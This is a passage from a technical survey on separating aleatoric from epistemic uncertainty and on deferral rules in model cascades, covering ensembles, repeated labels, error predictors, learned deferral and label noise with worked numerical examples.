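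The same thing can happen in classification. The earlier logistic regression could not fit probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 at three values of x and predicted 0.37 at all of them. After enough training, every model in an ensemble of such regressions would also predict 0.37. The ensemble would therefore estimate aleatoric uncertainty at 0.948 bits and epistemic uncertainty at zero, although the true aleatoric value is 0.469 bits.

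Group C is at risk for the same reason. If the small model is too small to distinguish the two kinds of case in C, retraining it from other starting weights will produce more networks that output 0.60. The mutual information is then zero in C as well as in B. A rule that defers cases with high mutual information would keep all 200 cases in C and lose the 60 extra right answers that the second decider could provide. Because cascades start with a small model, this failure is likely to occur where deferral would help most.

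Deep ensembles also miss part of the variation between models. All members learn from the same data set, so their disagreement reflects random starting weights and the order of training, but not how the predictions would change with another sample of data. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets from the artificial source and trained ten networks on each. These 200 networks varied more than a ten-member deep ensemble had indicated. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a different resample of one data set, still gave estimates that were too low. The researchers advise treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty.

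### Training that removes the disagreement

Better training can make an ensemble less informative. Young proves this for networks trained on many simulated data sets to take a whole data set as input and predict the label of a new case. In Young's two-region example, a hidden bit determines the likely label at X = 1, but all the data lie at X = 0 and reveal nothing about the bit. With 10% label noise, an ensemble whose disagreement reflected this ignorance would have half its members give label 1 a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. But the single prediction with the lowest expected log loss is 0.5, so successful training leads every member to predict 0.5.

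Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their mutual information was 0.33 bits after ten training steps and 0.0005 bits after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout. By the trained ensemble's estimate, the outcome would be as random as a fair coin toss. An operator who relied on that estimate would not defer the case, even though a second decider with experience of X = 1 would be right 90% of the time.

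A different problem arises when a model has more parameters than data points and can fit the data in many ways. Young analyses linear models trained from random starting weights of scale α. The variance of their predictions for an input x is

α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that the training data leave undetermined. A Bayesian whose prior for the true weights has scale τ would calculate τ² ‖Px‖². Doubling the starting scale therefore quadruples the reported uncertainty, although the data are the same.

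In the second result, the two formulas differ only by the constant factor (α/τ)², so the ensemble still ranks the inputs correctly by epistemic variance. An operator with a fixed number of review slots could use that ranking, but if the operator instead deferred every case above a set variance, the deferrals would depend on an arbitrary training choice. The agreement holds for linear models and a prior that treats all directions alike, and Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two extremes.

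### Splits that a small ensemble cannot produce

The number of members also limits which uncertainty values an ensemble can produce. If five members are each completely certain of a label, the average probability for any label must be a multiple of 0.2. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) maps which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a finite ensemble can reach. It proves where the boundary lies for two labels and conjectures the same pattern for more. For an ensemble of N members, the unreachable combinations all have an aleatoric part of at most 1/N bits.

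The limit matters most for confident predictions. Suppose the average probability of label 1 is 0.98, which has an entropy of 0.141 bits. In a very large ensemble, all of this could be epistemic, with 98% of members certain of label 1 and 2% certain of label 0. With five members, the most disagreement possible at that average is four members at 1.0 and one at 0.9, which gives 0.094 bits of aleatoric and 0.048 bits of epistemic uncertainty. At least 66% of the total will therefore look like noise, even if all of it is epistemic.

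Group C lies outside the unreachable region for five members, because its aleatoric part of 0.286 bits is above 0.2. A small ensemble still tends to understate the disagreement for this group. If five members are independent draws from the ideal ensemble, all five give the same output in 9% of cases, and the mutual information averages 0.56 bits instead of 0.685. With ten members, all ten agree in less than 1% of cases.

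Christensen and colleagues also trained image networks with between 4 and 41 million parameters. Both uncertainty estimates fell as the networks grew, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. Larger networks make more confident predictions, which puts more cases near the boundary where the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic one. Adding ensemble members raised the epistemic share again. An operator who upgrades the first model should not reuse the old threshold on mutual information, because a lower value may partly reflect the network's size.

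### Language models

Ensembles are expensive for large language models, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that mutual information has no tractable estimator at that scale. It uses the cheaper method of Grünefeld and colleagues, which needs only one model. The idea is that a prediction is uncertain if small changes to the model's weights would alter it. If g is the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the weights, then

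Var(p) ≈ gᵀ Cov(weights) g

Grünefeld and colleagues assume that the weights vary independently and by equal amounts, so the epistemic estimate is proportional to the squared length of g. Their aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p). For a report of 0.60 this is 0.24 in both group B and group C, so the estimates could differ between the groups only because of the gradient.

On small artificial problems, the epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with estimates from a slow but accurate sampling method. Results on real questions were weaker. On TruthfulQA, whose questions often have several plausible answers, the combined estimate distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average ROC AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it was close to chance.

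*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) varies the input instead of the model. It generates several clarified versions of an ambiguous question and compares the answers. A question about who won the 2010 World Cup might refer to football or another sport, and a model could be certain of the answer to each version. Disagreement between the answers to different versions counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty that remains within each version counts as epistemic. This reverses the usual reading, in which disagreement indicates ignorance. Treating the disagreement as aleatoric assumes that nobody will ask the user what they meant, so a second decider who can ask might still help.

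Ambiguous questions are hard for all such methods. Grünefeld and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tomov and others in which existing estimators did little better than chance on questions with substantial aleatoric uncertainty. When every question has one clear answer, almost all uncertainty is epistemic, so a score that measures total uncertainty can appear to measure epistemic uncertainty. A deferral system that performs well on such questions may therefore send ambiguous ones to a larger model that cannot resolve them either.

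### Which repairs help

*JUCAL* corrects the balance between the two kinds of uncertainty after training. It replaces the single setting of ordinary recalibration, which makes the averaged prediction more or less confident, with two settings. The first adjusts the confidence of each member, and the second stretches or shrinks the distance between the members' softmax inputs and their mean. For example, if two members' probabilities are 0.50 and 0.80, doubling that distance changes them to 0.33 and 0.89. The method chooses both settings to minimise log loss on held-out labels.

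Five-member ensembles with this correction had a lower log loss than ordinary 50-member ensembles on most of the 12 text-classification data sets tested, and running them took about a tenth of the computation. The correction suits ensembles whose members disagree on the right inputs but by the wrong amount, as in Young's linear example. It cannot help when the members agree exactly, because it only multiplies the disagreement, which in that case is zero.

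Other repairs aim to produce more disagreement among the members. Bootstrapping trains each member on a different sample of the data, and adding members reduces the limits that Christensen and colleagues describe. Young notes that an ensemble can reproduce the Bayesian posterior if developers draw the starting weights from the prior and anchor training to them, which standard training does not do. None of these steps lets a small network represent a pattern too complex for it.

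Mucsányi and colleagues suggest dropping the split and using a separate score for each purpose, such as the network's entropy for noise and the Mahalanobis score for unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis score did best at detecting distorted images in their benchmark, but they had trained it on distortions of the same strength, and the advantage disappeared at another strength. It also measures only unfamiliarity, so if the cases in group C are common in the training data, they will score low even though the model confuses them.

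Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. A calibration check is not enough, because the model's probability of 0.60 in group C matches the observed frequency. A more useful check is to run a stronger model on held-out cases where the ensemble's members agree on an uncertain probability. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time on some of these cases and the ensemble only 60%, the ensemble's ignorance has been counted as noise.

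## Estimating ignorance from repeated labels and past errors

Comparing models with each other cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Other methods compare the model with something outside it, such as a second label for the same input, its errors on held-out cases, or a larger model.

### What a second label reveals

With one label per case, groups B and C produce the same records, in which the model reports 0.60 and 60% of the labels are 1. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Barber that one cannot in general tell from such data how close a model is to the true probabilities without making assumptions about them.

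Suppose instead that every case has two labels, drawn independently from η(x). They agree with probability η(x)² + (1 − η(x))², which is 52% in B and 90.5% in C. They disagree with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), so the aleatoric variance is half the disagreement rate, or 0.24 in B and 0.0475 in C. Subtracting these values from the total variance of 0.24 gives the epistemic variances found earlier, zero in B and 0.1925 in C.

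Two labels can also measure the error of a single reported probability p. If the labels are Y₁ and Y₂, then

E[(Y₁ − p)(Y₂ − p) | x] = (η(x) − p)²

because the labels are independent once x is fixed. The product for one case is very noisy, but its average over many cases gives the model's mean squared distance from the truth, even if the model is miscalibrated.

The labels need to be independent, because a second doctor who has read the first doctor's note will agree too often. Noise will then be mistaken for ignorance, and cases like those in B will be sent for review.

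The result also applies only to sets of cases the operator can identify. An operator who pools all 400 cases with a report of 0.60 finds 71% agreement and calculates an epistemic variance of 0.096. This is the correct average, but it is too high for every case in B and too low for every case in C.

### Predicting pairs of labels

Johnson and colleagues train a network to predict both labels jointly, then measure how much its prediction of the second changes when it is given the first, which they call "cheating". If the network's prediction already equals η(x), the first label adds no information about the second.

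In group B, the probability that the second label is 1 stays at 0.60 whatever the first label is. In group C, it rises to 0.92 if the first label is 1 and falls to 0.12 if the first label is 0. The epistemic variance follows from the model's own probabilities:

V = P(Y₁ = 1) × [P(Y₂ = 1 | Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₁ = 1)]

For C this is 0.60 × (0.921 − 0.60) = 0.1925. The training data must contain pairs, but a new case needs no label, since the model can calculate what it would predict given a label of 1.

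Pairs of labels have different distributions in groups B and C, so a network trained on pairs can also lower its training loss by treating the groups differently, if it can recognise them. This would not lower the loss of a network trained on single labels, because 0.60 is the best prediction for both groups.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its single-label probabilities and the variances derived from the pairs are second-order calibrated. When such a model reports a variance V, the true probability differs from the reported one by √(V/β) or more in at most a share β of cases. For example, if the model gives label 1 a probability of 0.60 with a variance of 0.0005, the true probability is between 0.50 and 0.70 in at least 95% of such cases. Label 1 is then the better answer in nearly all of them, so a second decider with the same input could do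 almost no better.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10H, the small photographs with about 50 votes each. The networks learned from pairs of annotators' labels, and the researchers compared the estimated epistemic variance with the actual squared error on 5,000 other images. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the central pixels. The table gives averages per image, summed over classes. SNGP is a network design that accounts for an input's distance from the training data.

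| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate did not change when its error nearly tripled. Both pair-trained networks gave much higher estimates on the harder task, and the SNGP network's estimates were close to its actual error on both tasks.

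The method also works for text, where an answer may have a low probability only because it can be phrased in many ways. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, it gave the answer "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%, which rose to 3.2% after it saw that answer once. The fourfold rise indicates that the model did not know the digit, since a model that knew the true distribution of answers would not have changed its prediction. Filtering answers by the ratio of the two probabilities removed false statements at least as well as the other methods tested. However, some ratios were impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were extreme.

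### Higher-order calibration

The variance is only one summary of how the true probabilities differ among cases. Ahdritz and colleagues require the whole reported distribution to be correct. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs for which it reports a given distribution over η(x), the true values of η(x) follow that distribution. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over those inputs, and its epistemic estimate equals the actual spread of η(x) among them. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data's distribution, but it doesn't apply to individual inputs within a group.

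An operator can add this property to an existing classifier without retraining it. The operator groups inputs by the classifier's prediction and collects k independent labels for each of many inputs in a group, then reports the collection of observed vote shares as the distribution for every new input in that group.

The number of labels needed per input depends on the measure of uncertainty. Two are enough to estimate the variance without bias, because the variance computed from two votes averages exactly half the true aleatoric variance and can be doubled. No such correction exists for entropy. The entropy computed from two votes averages 0.48 bits in B, about half the true 0.971, but 0.095 bits in C, a third of the true 0.286. Estimating entropy therefore takes more labels per input, and the number grows with the precision required. When there are two possible labels, estimating the full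 distribution from the shares of k votes adds an average error of at most 1/(2√k) to the probabilities, or 0.1 with 25 labels.

The general guarantee from Ahdritz and colleagues requires about 74,000 inputs with two labels each to estimate a group's average aleatoric variance to within 0.025 with 95% confidence. An operator who only counts how often the two labels disagree needs about 740, by a standard bound on the error of an observed proportion.

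In the main experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues divided CIFAR-10H into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. The average error of the aleatoric entropy estimate was 0.501 with one label per image, 0.307 with two, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308, about the same as the method with two labels. On FER+, about 36,000 face photographs labelled by emotion, the error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.349 with two and 0.041 with ten. True entropy there averaged about 0.6 in the same units, so with one label the method missed practically all of the noise.

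Some tasks do not allow repeated labels. Whether a patient's mole turns malignant can be observed only once, and several doctors' predictions are no substitute for repeated outcomes. By contrast, a developer training a small model to imitate a large one can sample as many labels from the large model as the budget allows.

### Two successors from 2026

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test and correct any model that outputs a mean and an epistemic variance for two labels. The method adds a little random noise to both outputs, then fits smooth curves that predict Y₁ and the product Y₁Y₂ from them. The first curve estimates the average of η(x) among cases with similar outputs, and the second estimates the average of η(x)². The corrected variance is the second estimate minus the square of the first. If an ensemble outputs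 a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.05 only for cases in C, the correction raises the variance to 0.1925. But if its outputs are identical in B and C, the corrected variance for both groups is the pooled value of 0.096.

Adding noise to the reports makes the curves smooth enough to estimate reliably. The error in the measured calibration then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases with two labels, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases. Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method can shrink the error faster in this setting, apart from logarithmic factors.

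Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, use higher-order calibration to decide whether to answer, defer or abstain. They use the reported distribution to calculate how much of the expected loss a perfect second decider could remove and how much would remain. Their rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss plus any penalty for taking it, and the operator can change the loss or the penalties without retraining. Their main theorem is that the rule does nearly as well as the best rule that sees only the first model's prediction, assuming the second decider knows the true label probabilities.

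That benchmark can be weak. With the earlier losses of 0.30 for abstaining and 0.15 for a review, an operator who groups all 400 uncertain cases together would lose an average of 0.40 per case by answering and 0.375 by deferring to a perfect second decider. The best single action is therefore to abstain on all of them, for a loss of 0.30 per case. An operator who could separate the groups would abstain on B and defer C, for an average loss of 0.25. Peale and colleagues also report that their rule did not significantly improve on simpler baselines in some settings. They expect it to help when reducible and irreducible uncertainty are not too correlated across inputs.

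### Predicting the model's errors

Repeated labels measure ignorance through the noise. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, start from the model's mistakes instead. They train a second model, the error predictor, on the losses that the first model incurs on held-out cases. If e(x) is the predicted loss and a(x) is an estimate of the loss that noise makes unavoidable, the epistemic uncertainty is

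u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

This estimates the regret, the part of the expected loss that comes from not knowing η(x). The estimate includes errors that all members of an ensemble share, because those errors also appear in the held-out losses.

The error predictor needs only one label per case, but the noise estimate, a(x), must be obtained separately. Lahlou and colleagues suggest using repeated measurements, or setting a(x) to zero when the labels contain no noise. When they cannot estimate the noise, they also set a(x) to zero and treat the result as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. That bound can still rank cases properly if the noise is about equal everywhere.

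Any error in a(x) causes an equal and opposite error in u(x). The model's error rate of 0.40 in group B is entirely due to noise, so the correct value of u is zero. But as shown earlier, the average share of minority votes underestimates the noise when there are few votes, so u(x) wrongly includes the shortfall as ignorance.

| Votes per case | Estimated noise in B | Estimated ignorance in B |
|---|---|---|
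| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.298 | 0.102 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.005 |

At a review cost of 0.15, an operator with three votes per case would defer all of B and gain nothing. Underestimating ignorance does as much harm. If annotators see a blurrier image than the model does and the noise estimate for C is 0.30 instead of 0.05, the estimated ignorance is 0.10, which is below the review cost, so the operator doesn't defer cases that are worth deferring. Squared loss avoids the bias from few votes, because half the squared difference between two labels gives the correct noise on average, but it measures the error in the probabilities, not the number of mistakes that deferral could remove.

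For a well-calibrated model, the error predictor may contribute very little. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) proves that a loss predictor can improve on the model's own estimate of its loss only if the model violates *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. In the example, the model's confidence correctly implies an error rate of 0.40 in both B and C. An error predictor that cannot separate the two parts of C will predict the same rate, so only the noise estimate can distinguish C from B.

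The image experiment in *DEUP* doesn't test that distinction. Lahlou and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and applied it to photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual loss was 0.426 for *DEUP*, 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.287 for dropout. They set the noise to zero because measuring it would have required a human study. The result therefore supports the error predictor on unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't evidence for subtracting the noise, which deferral under label noise depends on.

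### Learning from a larger model's confidence

A cascade already contains a better-informed model, which can supply the missing comparison. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, ran a small and a large language model on the same text. They counted the small model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of one) as epistemic where the large model was confident, and as aleatoric where the large model was also unsure.

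They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict this label from the small model's internal activations. The trained probe runs without the large model. The main test used LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters and Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. To stop the probe from copying the small model's entropy, they included only tokens where that entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. The probe reached a ROC AUC of 0.93, while a threshold on the small model's entropy reached 0.54. Without further training, the probe scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on posts from a question-and-answer site.

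These scores come from an easier task than a real system would face. The test used only tokens for which the large model's entropy was near zero or in the same 2-to-3-bit range. When the researchers included the other tokens and divided the full set at 1 bit, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%, where chance is 50%.

They also tried a method that resembles pair prediction but needs no large model. They showed the small model one of its own candidate answers, repeated the prompt and checked whether the model copied the answer, which suggests ignorance. The ROC AUC was 0.68 for the same pair of LLaMA models, but close to chance for Pythia, another model family.

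Using a large model as the reference means counting that model's ignorance as noise. This is a flaw for measuring η(x), but it suits a cascade, because deferring a case the large model cannot resolve gains nothing, whether the cause is noise or ignorance. The training labels are also easy to obtain, since they require only running the large model on ordinary text. However, deferring may not help even when the large model is confident, because it may be wrong or may choose the answer the small model already preferred.

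*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) addresses both problems by training a deferral model on cases with known labels. The model learns to predict when the small model is wrong and the large one is right. With noisy labels, this target can still mislead. For example, the earlier reviewer names label 1 at random in 60% of the cases in B, while the small model always names it. Deferring these cases to the reviewer corrects the small model in 16% of them, which is what the target counts, but replaces a right answer with a wrong one in another 24%, so accuracy falls by 8 points.

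## Confidence thresholds and learned deferral rules under label noise

An operator with a score for each case still needs a rule for turning scores into decisions. The simplest rule defers every case in which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. It needs no extra training and often works well, but when label noise varies across cases, it can defer cases that no reviewer could decide better than the model. Learned rules use past answers from both the model and the reviewer to estimate where the reviewer does better.

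### When a confidence threshold is optimal

The best deferral rule ranks cases by the second decider's advantage, η_m(x) − η_h(x). A confidence threshold ranks them by the model's chance of being right, η_h(x), or an estimate of it. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the two rules give the same accuracy at every deferral rate if they rank cases in the same order, meaning that the advantage grows whenever η_h(x) falls.

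This happens when the second decider is equally accurate on every input. If that accuracy is 95%, its advantage is 0.95 − η_h(x), which depends only on η_h(x). Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a case close to this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where a tiny network deferred to a large and highly accurate one. The threshold was competitive with the learned rules.

Uneven label noise makes equal accuracy hard to achieve. In the three-group example, a second decider who sees only x and is equally accurate in every group could be right at most 60% of the time. The actual second decider has an advantage of 0 in group B and 0.30 in group C, but η_h(x) is 0.60 in both, so even an operator who knew η_h(x) exactly could not separate the two groups with a threshold.

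Label noise can also cause a confidence threshold to defer the cases that benefit least from deferral first. The threshold starts with the lowest-confidence cases, and these may be so noisy that the second decider is no more accurate on them than the classifier.

Whether confidence is a useful guide to deferral depends on the model. In *System Switch* (2026), fast models answered 600 questions and passed the ones they were least confident about to a slower reasoning model, which was right 69% of the time when it answered alone. Deferring by confidence beat deferring at random only when the fast model's confidence was informative, which it was not for the two most accurate models without task-specific training.

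*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a three-model cascade that starts with its strongest model. On three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first model deferred on 20% to 30% of the items. On a fourth type, every deferral rate tested lowered accuracy. The peaks probably overstate accuracy somewhat, because the researchers found them on the same items they used for scoring.

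### Learning the second decider's advantage

Jitkrittum and colleagues leave both models unchanged and train a small third model, g, which uses the first model's output to predict the advantage. Training g requires the second model's answers on held-out labelled cases. Once g is trained, the second model runs only on the cases that g selects. They compare three versions.

| Rule | What g learns to predict | Defer when |
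|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | Whether the second model is right (1 or 0) minus whether the first is | g(x) > c |
| Diff-Prob | The second model's probability for the recorded label minus the first's | g(x) > c |
| MaxProb | The second model's confidence | g(x) minus the first model's confidence > c |

The target of Diff-01 is 1, 0 or −1, and its average at x equals the advantage. Because the target counts harm as well as benefit, Diff-01 avoids the mistake of a rule trained only on corrections, which would defer group B to a reviewer who guesses.

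The other two targets are more fine-grained, but they can show an advantage for the second model even where both models give the same answer. In the larger part of C, label 1 has probability 0.95 and the first model already predicts it. If the second model assigned label 1 a probability of 0.95 there, the Diff-Prob target would average 0.315, although deferring would not correct any mistakes. MaxProb also depends on the second model being uncertain when it should be. When Jitkrittum and colleagues used a second model trained only on pictures of dogs, it was sometimes highly confident about pictures of other things.

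In their experiments, g is a small network that receives the first model's predicted label, its ten highest probabilities and the entropy of its output. With two labels, a single probability determines all of these. In the three-group example, that probability is 0.60 in both B and C, so g can learn only the average advantage of 0.15 and must treat the two groups alike, as a threshold does. To separate them, g would need more information, such as the original input or the first model's internal activations.

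### Tests with random labels

A model with many possible labels gives g more information. Jitkrittum and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and gave random labels to the training images from 0, 10 or 25 of its 100 classes. They trained ResNet-8 and the deeper ResNet-14 on this data, and used 5,000 held-out images to train g. When some classes were noisy, the learned rules were more accurate than the confidence threshold over a wide range of deferral rates. A cascade of three networks gave the same result.

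The learned rules did better because g can defer cases with middling confidence while leaving those with extremely low confidence, which mostly come from the randomised classes, to the classifier. A threshold has to defer the least confident cases first. Suppose 100 cases have a confidence of 0.05 and an advantage of zero, another 100 have a confidence of 0.50 and an advantage of 0.30, and there is time for 100 reviews. The threshold defers the first set and gains nothing, while a rule that has learned the pattern defers the second and gains 30 correct answers.

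Jitkrittum and colleagues repeated the test with a narrow network deferring to a wider one on Mini-ImageNet, a data set with naturally occurring label noise, at a noise rate of 60%. Diff-01 again clearly outperformed the confidence threshold.

The CIFAR-100 result depends on who the second decider is. Both networks are at chance on the affected classes because they were trained on the same random labels, but the photographs themselves aren't ambiguous, and a person could still recognise what they show. If the operator wants the correct class, the networks' shared uncertainty is therefore epistemic. This doesn't affect the choice between the two networks, since neither has an advantage. But if a person replaced the larger network, the affected cases would be among the best ones to defer, and a rule trained on the larger network's answers would keep them.

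### Where learning adds nothing

A learned deferral rule can overfit. In one experiment, the second model was trained on all of the dog pictures in ImageNet's training set but only 8% of the others, which made its advantage over the first model hard to predict. The learned rule Diff-01 did well on the cases used to train its network g but failed to generalise to new ones, even though g had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units.

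Jitkrittum and colleagues also describe two situations where learning is unlikely to improve on a threshold. In one, the second model outputs the true label probabilities and the first model already estimates them well. Predicting the second model's confidence is then the same task the first model was trained for, and g has no new information.

In the other, the second model's confidence can't be predicted from the first model's output. The best prediction g can make is then a constant, so MaxProb reduces to a confidence threshold. In groups B and C, for example, a second model that output the true probabilities would have a confidence of 0.60 in B and 0.95 in C, but g would predict 0.775 for both.

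More training data for g does not solve this. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that using an estimated advantage increases expected loss by at most twice the estimate's root-mean-square error. More held-out cases reduce part of that error. The rest comes from what g cannot represent, and in B and C it stays at 0.15 regardless of the number of cases.

### Training the classifier and the rule together

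Developers can also train the classifier itself to work with the second decider. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) distinguishes single-stage methods, which train the classifier and the deferral rule together, from two-stage methods, which keep the classifier fixed. It credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) with the single-stage approach, and Madras and colleagues with including a human expert's decisions in the loss.

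Madras and colleagues found that a model trained to defer was more accurate than one trained to abstain at every deferral rate they compared. The best deferring models also outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier working alone. The researchers attribute this to the model adapting to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses.

Mozannar and Sontag object that this training loss is not consistent, which means that minimising it may not give the best rule even with unlimited data. Their alternative adds one more output to the network, for deferring, alongside the outputs for the labels. If y is the recorded label and m is the expert's answer, the loss for one case is

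−log p_y − 1[m = y] log p_defer

The first term is the usual log loss. The second applies only when the expert is right, and it rewards the network for putting probability on deferral. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the outputs become

p_y = η_y(x) / (1 + η_m(x)) and p_defer = η_m(x) / (1 + η_m(x))

The system defers when p_defer is at least as large as every label's output. This matches the best rule when deferral carries no penalty. In group B, the outputs are 0.375 for label 1, 0.25 for label 0 and 0.375 for deferring. Label 1 and deferring tie because they are equally accurate. If the network cannot separate the two parts of C, its outputs there are 0.316, 0.211 and 0.474, in the same order, so the system defers.

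Training on the expert's answers also lets the network lower its loss by distinguishing B from C, because the expert is right 60% of the time in B and 90% in C. Training on single labels does not have this effect, but Diff-01 does if g receives the input.

Collecting these answers is easy when the second decider is a larger model but expensive when it is a person. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, tested a way to reduce this cost on ten simulated experts, each about 80% accurate. They took as few as two labelled answers per class from each expert and used a model of that expert's behaviour to generate the missing ones. As the number of real answers grew, the deferral system quickly approached the accuracy of one trained on complete records.

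Joint training can also damage the classifier. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain that each additional expert adds its accuracy to the denominator of p_y, which pushes the label outputs closer together. In noisy cases, the labels' true probabilities are already close. In group B, they differ by 0.20, and the difference between the outputs is only 0.125 with one expert and 0.05 with five equally accurate ones, so errors in training can more easily reverse the order of the labels.

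In ImageNet experiments, Liu and colleagues added experts who each specialised in five dog breeds. Every new expert brought useful knowledge, but the classifier's accuracy fell, and eventually so did the whole system's. Their remedy is to reward only the expert the network scores highest among those who answered correctly. Earlier researchers had found similar underfitting with a single expert when the loss includes a penalty for deferring.

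### Comparing where each model does well

Soen and colleagues also keep both models fixed but use a different method to learn how to compare them. They give each model an *ideal distribution*, which reweights the data towards cases the model handles well while staying close to the original data. The rule defers an input when its weight under the first model's ideal distribution is small compared with its weight under the second model's.

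One version of the weight is proportional to exp(−L(x)/γ), where L(x) is the model's expected loss at x. The temperature γ controls how much more weight easy cases get. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between the expected losses, so a threshold on the ratio reproduces the best deferral rule. With γ = 0.5 and a loss of 1 for each mistake, the ratio is 1 in group B and 0.55 in group C.

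But L(x) is an average over labels, and most data sets have only one label per input. Soen and colleagues therefore average the exponential of the loss instead of taking the exponential of the average loss. They can estimate this version from single labels. Its ratio is 1 in B and 0.72 in C.

Label noise makes the second version less exact. Suppose deferral raises the chance of a right answer by 0.10 in two cases, from 0.50 to 0.60 in the first and from 0.85 to 0.95 in the second. The ratio is 0.87 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, so a cutoff of 0.89 would defer only the first, noisier case. Soen and colleagues prove that this discrepancy disappears when labels involve no chance. When the aim is to minimise mistakes, choosing different temperatures for the two models also removes it.

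The main experiments used equal temperatures on CIFAR-100 and several medical image datasets. All the methods performed similarly on clean data. On corrupted data, the new losses ranked first or second and consistently beat a confidence threshold. Diff-01 did better in two of the corrupted settings but failed badly in another, perhaps because it overfitted.

In the noise condition, Soen and colleagues corrupted the labels used to train the two classifiers but trained the deferral rule on clean labels. An operator with noisy records may not have clean labels to spare, so these results may be better than that operator would get.

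### Uncertainty scores and learned rules on retinal images

A learned rule can also fail when new cases differ from those it was trained on. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, suspected that uncertainty scores would be more reliable in such cases. They compared two learned methods with thresholds on five scores, using about 101,000 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. The scores came from the softmax output, a ten-network ensemble, dropout, a Bayesian network and SWAG, a method that samples network weights from a distribution fitted during training.

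On images like the training data, both learned methods at first deferred the right cases, but one deteriorated once it deferred about 15% of the images and the other at about 40%. Small changes to the cost setting caused large jumps in how many images they deferred. Accuracy on the remaining images rose with the deferral rate for the softmax, Bayesian and SWAG scores, but fell for dropout.

Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added visual noise. Blurring had little effect on most methods. With visual noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more, and one learned method became worse at every deferral rate. On real photographs from a different camera, no model classified well enough for a meaningful comparison.

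These results favour uncertainty scores for abstention but provide little evidence about deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner measured accuracy only on the images that each model kept, and no second decider answered the rest. By that measure, removing group B is as good as removing group C. The training losses also contain no term for an expert's answers, so the learned methods could not learn where an expert does better. One of them mostly deferred images with glaucoma, which lowered its score but could be useful if a doctor reads those images well. The researchers also caution that they tested only two learned methods on one data set.

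### What flipped labels do to a learned rule

Noise in the labels used to train a deferral rule can bias it even when the rule has all the inputs it needs. When clerks record the wrong one of two labels at random with probability ρ, every measured advantage of one decider over another shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ, as the measured gain from deferral did earlier. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) gives the recorded probability of label 1 as (1 − 2ρ)η(x) + ρ. Any decider's chance of matching the records changes in the same way, so subtracting one decider's chance from another's cancels the added ρ and leaves the factor 1 − 2ρ.

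At ρ = 0.1, the measured advantage in group C is 0.24. If a review counts as 0.25 of a mistake, a rule trained on the records keeps all 200 cases, although deferring them would correct 60 mistakes and the reviews would count as only 50. Collecting more records with the same error rate would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong decision.

An operator who knows ρ can correct for this by dividing the measured advantage by 1 − 2ρ, or by multiplying the cost by the same factor, which lowers the threshold in the example to 0.20. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a general correction for training losses, due to Natarajan and others, that gives the same result when applied to the Diff-01 target. The operator has to get the flip rate from another source, such as an audit, and a wrong value introduces a new error. If the operator believes that ρ is 0.2 when it is 0.1, the corrected advantage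 in C is 0.40, and the rule would defer cases where the cost of review exceeds the gain.

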